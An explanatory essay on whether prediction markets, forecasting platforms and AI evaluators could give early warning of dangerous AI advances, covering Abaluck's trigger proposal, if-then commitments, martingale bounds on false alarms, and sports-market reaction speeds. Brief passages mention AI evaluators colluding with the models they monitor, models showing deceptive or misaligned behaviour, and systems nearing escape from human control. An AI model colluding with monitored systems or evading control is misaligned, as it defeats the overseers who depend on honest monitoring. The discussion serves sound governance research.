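# How fast crowd forecasts update, and whether they can give early warning of AI advances

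## What are crowd forecasts, and who wants to tie AI rules to them?

A crowd forecast combines the judgments or trades of many people into an estimate, such as a probability or a date. Prediction markets, forecasting platforms and panels of experts all produce them. Crowd forecasts have long existed for elections and economic statistics, and many now concern artificial intelligence, such as when a model will pass some test, whether Congress will enact an AI law, or how many people will work in a given occupation in five years. A few economists, safety researchers and officials want to use these forecasts to regulate AI, so that a rule takes effect, or at least somebody starts preparing, when the estimated danger rises. For this to work, the forecasts have to change before the events they predict happen.

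### Markets, platforms and panels

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens, and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose a contract on a new AI law trades at 30 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 40% expects to collect 40 cents per contract on average, so she buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who puts it at 20% sells, which pushes the price down. The price settles where buying and selling balance, and people read a price of 30 cents as a 30% probability.

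A contract's price only approximates the probability of the event. Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026), in *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, point out that traders who use contracts as insurance can bias the price, and that herding by enthusiasts can disconnect it from the underlying odds entirely. The wait for payment also lowers the price, because traders want at least the interest they could earn elsewhere. At 4% a year, a dollar that is certain to arrive in five years is worth about 82 cents today. So on an exchange that pays no interest on stakes, a five-year contract at 30 cents implies a probability of about 37%.

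People on a forecasting platform enter probabilities without buying anything. The platform scores each forecast once the outcome is known, and forecasters build up a track record. The scoring rule has to reward people for entering the probability they actually believe. One common rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is q but enters p expects a score of q(1−p)² + (1−q)p², which is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating and being too cautious both worsen the expected score.

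Metaculus is the most important platform for AI questions. Its main forecast, the community prediction, is a median that gives more weight to recent entries. In July 2026, for instance, the community prediction for *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* was 21%, with 820 forecasters. Money plays a small part. When Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh wrote that Metaculus contests on the labor market offer little financial reward, a Metaculus employee replied that its labor automation tournament had a $35,000 prize pool and also included paid "Pro Forecasters" from the top 0.2% of the site's users.

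A repeated expert panel surveys the same specialists at intervals. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, recently asked leading economists, AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in past forecasting tournaments) about AI and the economy. The AI experts tended to predict faster growth than the economists, and opinions varied enormously. The institute paid the economists to take part, but Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh note that the economists had essentially no stake in being right. A panel also has a built-in delay, because its published number can't change between rounds.

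### What resolution criteria do

Every one of these forecasts needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the event counts as having happened. These rules determine what the probability refers to. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, a market contract available through a cryptocurrency wallet, uses the Library of Congress to verify the outcome. It also counts restrictions on exporting AI software to particular countries, provided the restrictions apply to large language models. Its price could therefore rise because of trade policy toward China that has nothing to do with safety. The Metaculus question accepts an executive order as well as a statute. Each number therefore differs slightly, and in a different way, from the chance of AI safety regulation.

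The Solflare contract also bars anyone with material non-public information from trading. This rule is common in finance, but it excludes the people who would know first.

Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh set four tests for a workable contract. Anyone must be able to check the outcome objectively, the underlying data must keep appearing in the same form, the quantity must be too big for a trader to manipulate, and enough people must care. Their example of a hopeless contract is one on whether AI will have *caused* sales of Cheerios to double by 2030, which fails because only the sales can be observed, not their cause. A contract on official employment in a named occupation passes because the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the figure.

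Questions about danger from AI tend to fail the first test. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how vague commitments made it hard to write a question on whether AI companies would break their own safety promises. Anthropic, for example, had promised security that would make outside attackers "unlikely" to steal its models, but had not said whether "unlikely" meant a probability below 50%, or who would judge it. The post ends up with pages of definitions and footnotes for four questions, and they probably need about that much detail.

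### The case for a forecast trigger

A trigger is a threshold, chosen in advance, that sets off a policy response once a forecast crosses it. Legislators could agree on the rule now and have it apply only if the estimated danger got high enough. This could help regulators avoid acting too late or too readily. By the time there is proof that a model can help someone build a biological weapon, the model already exists and many people may have copies, but acting on every worry would deprive the public of a lot of useful technology over dangers that never materialize. People who expect a catastrophe in two years and people who think it is a fantasy could in principle vote for the same law, since each side expects the forecasts to support its view.

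The drawback is that a forecast is a judgment. A regulator can rerun a test of what a model can do, but can't check a 10% forecast for next year the same way, because the year happens only once. A forecast may also change once a policy depends on it.

### Abaluck's proposal

The most detailed scheme comes from the economist Jason Abaluck. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (June 2026), he proposes that regulators act on forecasts of bad events "rather than waiting for dangerous capabilities to be revealed", though most of the forecasters would be machines.

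Under the proposal, a government agency or its contractor would build a set of AI forecasting systems, which Abaluck calls evaluators, on top of the most advanced models. The evaluators would get read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every frontier lab (a company at the leading edge of AI development). To protect trade secrets, they would run in a sealed environment with no outgoing network connection and output only probabilities and a confidential record of their reasoning for regulators. The evaluators should come from different developers, to make it harder for them to collude with the models they watch, and the labs shouldn't know which evaluators are in use.

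Each evaluator then separately estimates the probability of specific disasters within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. These forecasts are conditional on the lab continuing its current or planned research, or deploying a certain model. Using several horizons shows how the risk is spread over the year. If a 10% yearly risk were spread evenly, the one-month figure would be about 0.9%. If the one-month figure were 6% instead, most of the yearly risk would fall in the first month.

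Abaluck wants each forecast to be as precise as a commercial market contract, and he lists five things it must specify. In his example, the condition is that OpenAI deploys a model called GPT-7 with general access before June 2028 and without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The outcome is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people. The deadline is June 2029, the scope is the whole world, and access to GPT-7 must have been a necessary or substantial cause. The causation requirement raises the Cheerios problem, because someone would have to establish what part GPT-7 played in the incident. Such events are also so rare that they can hardly ever show whether the evaluators are accurate, so Abaluck would also have them forecast more frequent things, such as release dates, benchmark scores and minor security incidents, and score them on those.

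The probabilities go onto a dashboard, and a rule chosen beforehand reduces them to one headline figure. Abaluck suggests taking the largest as one option. The choice of rule can change what regulators do. Suppose the dashboard shows three independent dangers at 4%, 6% and 7%. The maximum is 7%, but the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − (0.96 × 0.94 × 0.93), or about 16%. With a threshold of 10%, regulators who use the maximum do nothing, while those who use the combined chance call a halt. Abaluck also has no rule for when the evaluators disagree, which seems a bigger gap than the choice of headline figure because he wants them to be different from one another.

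He thinks the natural response when the headline figure crosses the threshold is to pause frontier development, which would allow time for a long audit. The pause ends when the forecast probability of disaster, given that work resumes, has fallen and stayed down for a fixed period. This is a real advantage over most calls for a pause, which include no condition for ending it.

Abaluck gives one example of a threshold: if the risk of an extinction event within the next year exceeded 10%, immediate action would be necessary. He leaves the rest to later analysis and concedes that even a modest risk could justify a shutdown. If the forecasts are well calibrated, then in nine out of ten cases where the risk is put at exactly 10%, no extinction would have followed even without a pause. So even a trigger that works as intended would mostly go off when no extinction was coming, and a government would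 have to defend that to the public each time. Abaluck also grants that regulators would ideally know how much each possible measure reduces the risk, and that his conditional forecasts show only that some action is needed.

The scheme does use human forecasters and public markets. The evaluators must perform well against human forecasters before anyone relies on them. By Abaluck's own analysis, they don't yet match superforecasters, and until they do, superforecasters also supply predictions, though less often. Public prediction market prices are one input to the evaluators' forecasts and one benchmark for judging them. Labs could also run internal markets, with seed money that employees would have to trade. But no public market price or Metaculus median triggers any action. Abaluck doubts that public markets would be enough on their own, since each contract needs many traders before its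 price means much, and he thinks regulators need information from inside the labs in close to real time.

### Tripwires and canaries

Abaluck is reacting against a different approach, which ties safeguards to what a model can already do. Its best-known statement is Holden Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and development or deployment waits until they are. Karnofsky (2024) followed it that December with a second paper on which capabilities should trigger protections.

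Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The tripwire is a model's ability to coach a malicious person without deep expertise so well that the person has a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10%) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Such a person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months. Once a model can do that, its developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such help, and must store it so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it.

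It is hard to tell whether a model has reached the tripwire, because nobody can run the ideal experiment, in which novices try to build the weapon with the model's help. Testers instead use tests such as a biology quiz, since a model that does badly on one probably can't replace an expert adviser. These tests are easier than the real task, so a developer can leave a buffer and act when results suggest that the tripwire is near.

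So if-then commitments aren't purely reactive, and Abaluck slightly overstates the contrast. But the buffer is measured in capability, so how much time it gives depends on how fast models improve. A developer that acts when a model gets 80% of the way to the tripwire has four months to prepare if models gain five points a month, but no time if the next release gains thirty. Abaluck also worries that the capabilities people measure may be poor proxies for danger, so the dangerous change could come in a capability nobody was testing.

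Companies took up if-then commitments quickly. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies by December 2025. Nine had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the policies against practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The median company got 18%, and even a composite of the companies' highest scores reached only 54%. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, another LessWrong post, argues that tripwires written in 2020 would surely have included behavior that looks deceptive or misaligned, and that AI models have since crossed or nearly crossed those lines without any pause.

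One of the early policies, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, contained a kind of forecast trigger. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes in a note, OpenAI promises stronger security if "we reach (or are forecasted to reach)" a high level of risk. The forecast is the company's own, and outsiders would have had no way to tell when the forecast had reached that level.

A third approach looks for early signs instead of estimating probabilities. In *Artificial Canaries*, which first appeared in 2021, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) distrust surveys that ask experts for dates, because the questions are often ambiguous, the respondents have no training in forecasting, and the answers don't show why experts disagree or what would change their minds. They would rather ask which advances would make others possible.

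Their method has experts list the milestones leading to an event of concern. The experts then draw a causal graph, with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first permits progress on the second. The "canaries", named after the birds that warned miners of bad air, are milestones that have many outgoing arrows or that all later progress must pass through. To illustrate, they used interviews with 25 experts about what machine learning still lacked and drew the graph themselves. They identified three canaries on the road to human-level AI, including flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and reuse it in new settings. They would set a low threshold for canaries because they consider a missed warning worse than wasted monitoring.

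Cremer and Whittlestone suggest that crowd forecasts from prediction platforms could serve as a supplement by predicting progress toward the canaries. This is arguably a better use of a crowd than asking it about extinction, because these milestones are nearer and someone can check them. But the value of the warning then depends on the graph, and they describe theirs as far from definitive.

### Public forecasts in actual rules

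Proposals to let a public market price or a platform's median trigger an AI rule automatically are hard to find, and no government appears to have adopted one. The strongest supporters of prediction markets mostly want them to inform decisions. Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh ask AI labs, technology companies and donors to pay for markets on employment, wages and AI capabilities, so that students can choose careers and governments can plan retraining. *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?*, a short forum post, suggests that markets could also keep policymakers aware of what is happening inside the labs. It cites Joe Biden's replacement as a presidential candidate in 2024 as a big political decision that followed market movements. It may have been, but the people involved had many other reasons to worry. Relevant prices are also scarce for now. Asterisk's *Are Prediction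 Markets Good for Anything?* found that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections account for over 80% of trading on Polymarket, one of the largest exchanges.

Other proposed triggers for AI rely on officials' judgment or on tests. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024) would have governments' AI safety institutes judge when systems are too close to escaping human control. A study for the European Commission, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, recommends a "dual-trigger" that combines two kinds of measurement, capability thresholds and safety benchmarks.

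The nearest thing to an official use of timeline forecasts is also European. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 offers one way to comply. The European Commission accepts the code as adequate for demonstrating compliance. Under the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, developers define their own tiers for each major risk, based mainly on what a model can do. They must then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They must justify the estimate, which may be a range of dates or a probability distribution and "may take into account aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers".

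That clause gives crowd forecasts only a small role in regulation. The drafters wrote "may", and the clause's ending suggests they had pooled industry estimates in mind at least as much as Metaculus. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, the signatories considered combining different companies' estimates into an overall industry view at a taskforce meeting in March 2026. METR (2025) has published a template for complying with the code that includes a section for "Estimated timelines to higher tiers". These estimates are for planning, however. The safeguards in the same part of the code apply to a tier only once a model has reached it, so a company whose forecast moved from 2029 to next spring would have to explain the new dates but would not have to install new safeguards until the model arrived. The experts who led the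 drafting also warned that nobody at the EU's AI Office had the job of scanning the frontier of AI development, and they asked for a foresight unit.

All of these schemes depend on the warning arriving in time. Abaluck's evaluators have to reach 10% while there is still something to pause, and a European developer's estimate has to shorten early enough for its engineers to build the safeguards. Cremer and Whittlestone state that their method assumes a time lag between milestones, and that in some cases very rapid progress might follow a canary. A public crowd forecast can fail to warn its users in time for two reasons. Forecasters may be slow to take in public evidence, or the decisive evidence may stay inside a company until the day of the announcement, in which case even a perfect outside forecaster would have had nothing to react to.

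## How much warning could a perfectly updated forecast give?

Even a forecast that correctly reflected every piece of public evidence the moment it appeared could give only limited warning. The limits come from probability theory, so they apply equally to a market, a panel and a set of AI evaluators.

### Why nobody can predict a correct forecast's next move

A forecaster who is sure that tomorrow's evidence will justify a probability of 60% already has reason to say 60% today. Usually she isn't sure, but the same logic holds on average. Today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale and write it as

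E[pₜ₊₁ | information at time t] = pₜ

where pₜ is the probability at time t and E stands for the expected value. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%. After it, the chance is either 50% or 0%, with equal probability, and the average of those is 25%. The forecast is certain to move, but its expected change is zero.

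This is a theorem for a correct probability, but Aldous (2013) points out in *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability* that it is only a hypothesis for a market price. He knows of no satisfactory argument that the price at which buyers and sellers balance must move the way a correct probability would, so he checks the hypothesis against data.

### How often a trigger fires, and how often wrongly

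Suppose the forecast starts at p and regulators set the trigger at q. A gambler decides to wait and buy one contract if the price ever reaches q. The contract costs her at least q and pays 1 if the event happens. If the price is a martingale, no rule for when to bet can give her an expected profit or loss, so her average spending equals her average winnings. She spends at least q times the chance of an alarm. She wins at most p, because p is the chance that the event happens at all. So

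P(alarm) ≤ p / q

A correct forecast that starts at 5% therefore reaches 50% in at most 10% of cases.

If the forecast moves without jumps, it stands at exactly q when the alarm goes off. The event then follows with probability q, and the alarm is false in a share 1 − q of cases. With a trigger of 50%, half the alarms are false. Such a forecast also can't get to 100% without passing through 50%, so every event gets a warning. For 1,000 questions that start at 5%, the numbers come out like this:

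| Trigger | Alarms | Events with a warning | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 50 | 450 |
| 20% | 250 | 50 | 200 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 80% | 62.5 | 50 | 12.5 |

Better forecasters wouldn't get rid of these false alarms. A lower trigger goes off earlier and more often, so legislators have to decide how many false alarms an earlier warning is worth. A 10% trigger, like the one in Abaluck's example, would go off for half of all questions that start at 5%.

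Aldous's data come from trading on the 2012 Republican presidential nomination at an exchange called Intrade. Commentators thought an unusual number of candidates had risen and fallen. If no candidate starts above 20%, the expected number who ever reach 20% is 1/0.2, or five, and five did. Only Mitt Romney won, so four of the five alarms were false, which is exactly the share 1 − q. The formula was less accurate at low prices, where it gives eight candidates reaching 12.5% and ten did.

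Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026), in *Extreme-Path Benchmarks for Sequential Probability Forecasts*, work out the false-alarm rate among events that never happen. For a correct forecast without jumps, the chance of peaking at q or higher and then coming to nothing is

P(peak ≥ q | no event) = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − q) / q]

which is about 5.3% for p = 5% and q = 50%. Jumps can only lower it. They then compared the live win probabilities that the broadcaster ESPN published from 2018 to 2024 with the corresponding formula for two-team games. Football fitted well. In basketball, the losing team's probability had peaked too high too often: peaks that should occur in at most 10% of games occurred in 13%. The table is therefore a best case, and a forecast that overreacts to news will set off more false alarms.

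The same arithmetic applies to ending an alarm. Abaluck wants a pause to end once the forecast has fallen and stayed down. Suppose the alarm starts at 50% and ends at 25%, and the pause itself has no effect. A correct forecast that moves without jumps will fall from 50% to 25% before the event in two cases out of three. In half of those cases it will later climb back to 50%, so a regulator following this rule would have to reimpose half of the pauses it lifted, even if nobody made an error.

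### An event that gives no warning

The forecast may jump past the trigger straight to 100%, rather than rising through it as assumed so far. Suppose an event has a constant 2% chance of happening each month, with no sign beforehand of which month it will be. The chance that it happens within a year is 1 − 0.98¹², or 21.5%. If a month passes without it, eleven months remain and the correct forecast falls to 19.9%. After six months without the event, the forecast is 11.4%, and with one month left it is 2%. Whenever the event happens, the forecast jumps to 100%.

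A 50% trigger never fires before the event, so the warning time is zero. The bound p/q allows an alarm in up to 43% of cases but doesn't guarantee any. The forecast is still a martingale. In the first month it has a 2% chance of jumping to 100% and a 98% chance of falling to 19.9%, which average to its starting value of 21.5%.

Lowering the trigger doesn't help much. With a 10% trigger, the alarm is on from the first day and turns off after seven months, when the forecast drops to 9.6%. The forecast falls because less time remains before the fixed deadline, even though the monthly risk hasn't changed. Abaluck's evaluators would instead forecast the next twelve months each time, and their correct answer would stay at 21.5% until the event. The alarm would therefore be on the whole time if the trigger were below 21.5%, and never if it were above.

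Whether an event looks like this can depend on what the observer knows. *Modeling Credit Risk with Partial Information* (Cetin, Jarrow and colleagues, 2004) describes a firm whose managers see its exact cash balance, while investors see only that the firm is in financial distress and for how long. The firm defaults if its cash balance has been negative for a set period and the shortfall then doubles. Managers can see the default coming, but it takes investors by surprise even if they reason perfectly. Investors can only estimate a rate of default, which in this model is 1 divided by twice the time in distress, or about 4% a month after one year and 2% a month after two.

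Employees of an AI company who watch a model's test scores rise during training are in the same position as the managers. Outsiders who know only that the company is training something are more like the investors, and their best forecast may be much like the one in the 2% example. Updating faster would give them no extra warning.

### A steady drift need not mean slow updating

People often take a forecast that moves in the same direction day after day as a sign of lag. The blogger Scott Alexander raised this concern when a Metaculus forecast about a war fell almost every day. He noted that if traders could see such a pattern in a stock, somebody would bet on it continuing, and that betting would end the pattern. The forum post *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* took up his question, and a reader replied with a counterexample.

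If someone rolls a ten-sided die once a day for ten days, the chance that a 0 will come up at least once is 65%. As long as no 0 appears, the correct forecast falls every day, to 61%, 57%, 52%, 47%, 41%, 34%, 27%, 19%, 10% and finally 0%, even though no forecaster has been slow to update. A trader who bet on the decline would earn a few cents on most days and lose heavily on the day a 0 came up. The chance of ten rolls without a 0 is 35%, so long declines like this aren't rare.

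The drift looks suspicious only because the observer is looking at a run in which nothing happened. Many AI questions likewise ask whether a model will do something by a certain date, so a correct forecast on them should fall during a quiet period. Questions that ask for the date itself can mislead in a similar way. If an event has a constant 2% chance of happening each month, the median wait is about 34 months, and it is still about 34 months after a year in which nothing happens. A correct forecast of the date therefore moves one month later every month, even though this makes the forecasters look as if they never learn.

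Augenblick and Rabin describe a version in which the forecast drifts upward. A politician will win unless he makes a gaffe, and he has a 50% chance of getting to election day without one. His chance of winning rises with each day that passes without a gaffe. They show that one such steady rise can never prove, at any reasonable level of confidence, that the forecaster is updating wrongly. It is still some evidence of slow updating, because slow forecasters produce steady drifts more often than prompt ones do, but it takes many questions to tell them apart.

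### What lag costs

Now suppose the evidence is public but forecasters update slowly. Eight weeks before an event, news comes out that should raise the forecast from 10% to 80%, and the threshold for a warning is 50%. A perfectly updated forecast crosses that threshold immediately and gives eight weeks of warning. If the published forecast instead closes 20% of the remaining gap each week, it reaches 24% after one week, 35% after two, 44% after three and 51% after four, which leaves only four weeks of warning.

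If the forecast closes only 5% of the gap each week, it is at 34% when the event happens. It would take about 17 weeks to pass 50%, so it gives no warning. In general, a forecast that closes a share k of the gap each week is at 80 − 70(1 − k)ⁿ percent after n weeks. To cross the 50% trigger within eight weeks, k has to be at least about 10%.

Lag does more damage when the evidence is only just strong enough to trigger an alarm. If the news should have lifted the forecast to 55% instead of 80%, the forecasters who close 20% of the gap each week would take about ten weeks to pass 50%, and they too would miss the event. Regulators can compensate by lowering the trigger. If the news warrants 80%, even the forecast that closes 5% of the gap each week reaches a 25% trigger in five weeks, three weeks before the event. But for a prompt forecast that starts at 10% and moves without jumps, lowering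 the trigger from 50% to 25% doubles the chance of an alarm from 20% to 40% and raises the share of alarms that are false from half to three quarters.

A forecast that updates slowly is not a martingale. Anyone who has read the news and sees the forecast at 24% can predict that it will be around 35% next week. In a market, they can buy at 24 cents and sell at 35, and traders who do this push the price up sooner. On a platform without trading, nobody can profit by correcting the combined forecast.

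### How to measure lag

In that example, the right probability was 80% by assumption. Nobody knows the right probability for a real forecast. Researchers have found several ways around this, but they all need data that is rarely available for AI questions.

The simplest method needs only the history of the forecast. If forecasters take in news at once, one revision doesn't help to predict the next, but if they take it in slowly, successive revisions tend to go in the same direction. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, examined forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found that successive revisions were positively correlated in 50 of 51 tests, which is strong evidence that the forecasts were slow to reflect news.

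The method needs a fair number of revisions. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) shows that researchers with only a few forecasts of each event can pool several events to get a more powerful test. Noise can also distort the results. A stray entry that raises the forecast on Monday and drops out on Tuesday creates a negative correlation between revisions, and *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* found this pattern on questions with few predictions. The sample also has to include questions on which the event happened. Someone who studies only AI milestones that nobody has reached yet leaves out the jumps that occur when a milestone is reached, and will find momentum even in perfect forecasts.

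Augenblick and Rabin compare how much a forecast moves with how much uncertainty it removes. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes, Σ(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)², and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a correct forecast, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. Once a question has resolved, no uncertainty is left, so the expected total movement is p₀(1 − p₀), where p₀ is the first forecast. In the two-coin example, this is 3/16. A path from 25% to 50% to 0% has a movement of 5/16, and a path straight to 0% has a movement of 1/16. The average over the four possible outcomes is 3/16.

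Dividing average movement by average uncertainty reduction gives a ratio that should be 1. Forecasters who underreact tend to score below 1, and those who overreact tend to score above it. When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who had forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, the ratio was 1.20, or 20% too much movement. So forecasters aren't always slow to update, but an average can hide slowness. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A trigger depends mostly on strong evidence, so a crowd could move too much from week to week and still reach the trigger late.

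The test also needs many resolved questions. Augenblick and Rabin advise using it only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. A question that starts at 10% contributes 0.09 on average, so reaching 3 takes about 33 such questions. Even then, the test often misses moderately slow updating. In simulations with forecasts that started at 50%, it detected forecasters who gave evidence 85% of its proper weight only 13% of the time with 10 questions, and 63% of the time with 100. The simulated questions were independent, but a single model release can move dozens of AI questions at once, so a hundred of them may hold only as much information as ten.

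Forecasts of dates are even harder to test. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if forecasters publish only an expected value, such as an average arrival date, no sequence of revisions can show that they updated incorrectly. A five-year revision may be far too large for someone who was nearly certain of the date but normal for someone who had no idea. The test works only if forecasters also state how uncertain they are.

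The test's most serious weakness for early warning is that it can't detect when forecasters ignore evidence. Suppose a crowd forecasts 10%, ignores all evidence, and changes its forecast only when the outcome is announced. One time in ten the forecast jumps to 100%, a movement of 0.81, and nine times in ten it drops to 0%, a movement of 0.01. The average is 0.09, exactly what it should be. This crowd passes the test, and so does a crowd that had no evidence to use, so the movement of a forecast alone can't distinguish between them.

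To separate them, a researcher needs an independent estimate of how far the news should have moved the forecast. In *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?*, Angelini and De Angelis (2026) regress the change in the market price on the change in a benchmark probability over the same minute. A slope of 1 means the price adjusted to the news fully and at once, and a slope below 1 means it underreacted. For live basketball, they estimate a slope of about 0.64. They then test whether the shortfall predicts price changes over the next few minutes. Since later news also moves the price, a stricter version of the test subtracts any later change in the benchmark. If the shortfall still predicts price changes, traders were catching up on old news.

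This requires a record of exactly when each piece of news arrived, frequent prices before and after it, and a reliable benchmark. In sport, the benchmark comes from the results of many earlier games with a similar score and a similar time left. For AI, there is no large set of past cases in which a company released a model with a given test score and then did or didn't reach some milestone within the year, so any benchmark would be somebody's judgment.

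Even without a benchmark, later drift can sometimes show that a forecast updated slowly. If a price rises ten points in the hour after an announcement and another ten over the following week, with no further news, it was probably slow to react. In 2026, though, a week without further AI news is hard to find. The starting time is also often unclear, because word of a result can spread through rumors, leaks and partial demonstrations before the announcement. A researcher who measures from the press release will miss any delay before it.

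## How quickly do busy markets absorb public news?

Researchers timing a market's response to news mostly study sport, because everyone can see when a team scores. In busy sports markets, prices move within a minute and finish adjusting within several more minutes. Political news takes longer to interpret, and traders may never agree on what it means.

### Basketball, minute by minute

Angelini and De Angelis estimated their slope of 0.64 using prices from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange where people trade contracts on which team will win an NBA game. They matched the prices, minute by minute, to the league's log of every basket, foul and turnover in 1,438 games between April 2025 and May 2026, which gave them about 410,000 observations. They used the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell as the price.

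To estimate what the price should have been, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts the winner from the last price before the game, the score, the time left, recent scoring and home advantage. They left out the live price so the model couldn't copy the market, and they predicted each game with a version fitted only to other games. The model was as accurate as the market. Both had a Brier score of 0.164 (lower is better), compared with 0.211 for the last price before the game.

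Prices moved quickly and in the right direction. A three-point shot raised the scoring team's price by 3.7 cents on average within the minute, and taking the lead raised it by 4.5 cents. On average, though, the moves were too small. The slope of 0.64 is β in the equation

Δp = α + βΔq + controls

where Δp is the change in the price over one minute and Δq is the change in the benchmark. The controls include the score, the time left and how actively people were trading. When the benchmark rose by 10 points, the price rose by about 6.4 points in the same minute.

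Errors in the benchmark could bring β below 1 even in a perfect market, because sensible traders would ignore meaningless changes in somebody else's model. Angelini and De Angelis reply that if the shortfall were only noise, it wouldn't predict later prices, and it does. After a shortfall of 10 points, the price typically moved another 1.5 points in the benchmark's direction over the next minute, 2.0 points over five minutes and 2.4 over fifteen. When they subtracted later changes in the benchmark, the five-minute figure rose to 4.6 points and the fifteen-minute figure to 4.8. Four other versions of the benchmark gave slopes between 0.637 and 0.698, and leaving out old or unreliable quotes made little difference.

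The raw figures are better evidence than the adjusted ones. If the benchmark jumps too high by mistake and drops back a minute later while the price doesn't change, subtracting the benchmark's fall makes it look as if the price had caught up.

The raw figures also suggest that the lag is milder than a slope of 0.64 implies. If the whole shortfall had been lag, prices should eventually have made up nearly all of it, but they made up only about a quarter in fifteen minutes. Much of the rest is probably error in the benchmark. Timing also matters, because when a basket is scored ten seconds before the end of a minute, traders have only ten seconds to respond within that minute. More than half of the catching up happened in the next minute.

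### Why the errors survive

Traders would normally eliminate such predictable drift, but on Kalshi it is too small to cover the cost of trading. A trader has to buy at the lowest price anyone is asking and sell at the highest price anyone is bidding, so she loses the difference if she buys and sells in quick succession. For shortfalls of at least two points, Angelini and De Angelis calculate that following the drift for five minutes would earn 0.87 cents per contract at the midpoint between those prices, but lose 0.92 cents at the prices a trader could actually get. That loss excludes Kalshi's fee, which Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, puts at an average of about 1.3 cents per contract in sports.

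How fully prices absorb conspicuous news depends on how easy it is to trade. Angelini and De Angelis scored each minute for how conspicuous its events were and for how hard it was to trade, as measured by wide gaps between bids and offers, low volume and few open contracts. When trading was heavy, prices absorbed conspicuous events, such as lead changes and long scoring runs, more fully than ordinary ones. This advantage shrank as trading thinned. They estimate that it disappears when conditions are nearly two standard deviations thinner than average, and that beyond that point prices absorb conspicuous news less fully than ordinary news. Traders presumably still notice that the lead has changed, but acting on it costs them more.

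These differences are only a few tenths of a point. A larger gap appears in the last five minutes of close games, when β falls to 0.51, compared with 0.70 in the rest of the fourth quarter. At that stage, a single basket can swing the result, and another may follow within seconds. This is a bad sign for anyone who wants a warning, because prices lagged most when the most important evidence was arriving.

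### Goals, near misses and surprises

A correct forecast can drift because nothing happens, as with the ten-sided die, and this complicated early research on soccer betting. A team that leads 1–0 becomes more likely to win with every minute that passes without another goal. In an example from *The Role of Surprise* (Choi and Hui, 2012), a slightly stronger team that leads 1–0 after half an hour has a 78% chance of winning, and the correct figure rises gradually until somebody scores. The paper also describes how the economists Ricard Gil and Steven Levitt saw prices drift for ten to fifteen minutes after goals in the 2002 World Cup and concluded that the market was inefficient, but prices in an efficient market would also drift after a goal.

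Reade and Croxson (2014), in *Information and Efficiency*, avoided this problem by studying goals scored just before half-time. Nobody plays during the fifteen-minute break, so the correct price should stay roughly constant, and any drift would mean the market was still absorbing the goal. They found no drift, although they had only 53 such matches.

*How Market Prices React to Information* (Gauriot and Page, 2026), a larger study, compared shots that hit the goalpost and went in with shots that hit the post and bounced out. Whether such a shot goes in is close to random, so the misses show how prices would have moved without the goal. In a 2012 match between Nuremberg and Cologne, for example, Nuremberg hit the post four times and scored twice. Its price jumped after both goals and didn't react to the misses.

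According to an earlier version of the paper, Gauriot and Page (2020), the data cover 7,703 matches in Europe's five biggest leagues, with an average of £1.8 million traded per match on the British exchange Betfair. They include 970 goals off the post and 4,206 misses. People who bought the scoring team's contract just after a goal didn't make money on average, whereas they would have if the market had underreacted. The exception was large shocks late in the match, after which prices briefly moved too little. This underreaction fits the finding by Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler that people underreact to strong evidence.

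Soccer prices may look better than basketball prices partly because of how the exchange works. Betfair suspends trading for about two minutes after a goal, which gives people time to work out the new odds before it resumes. Basketball traders have to keep up with frequent baskets.

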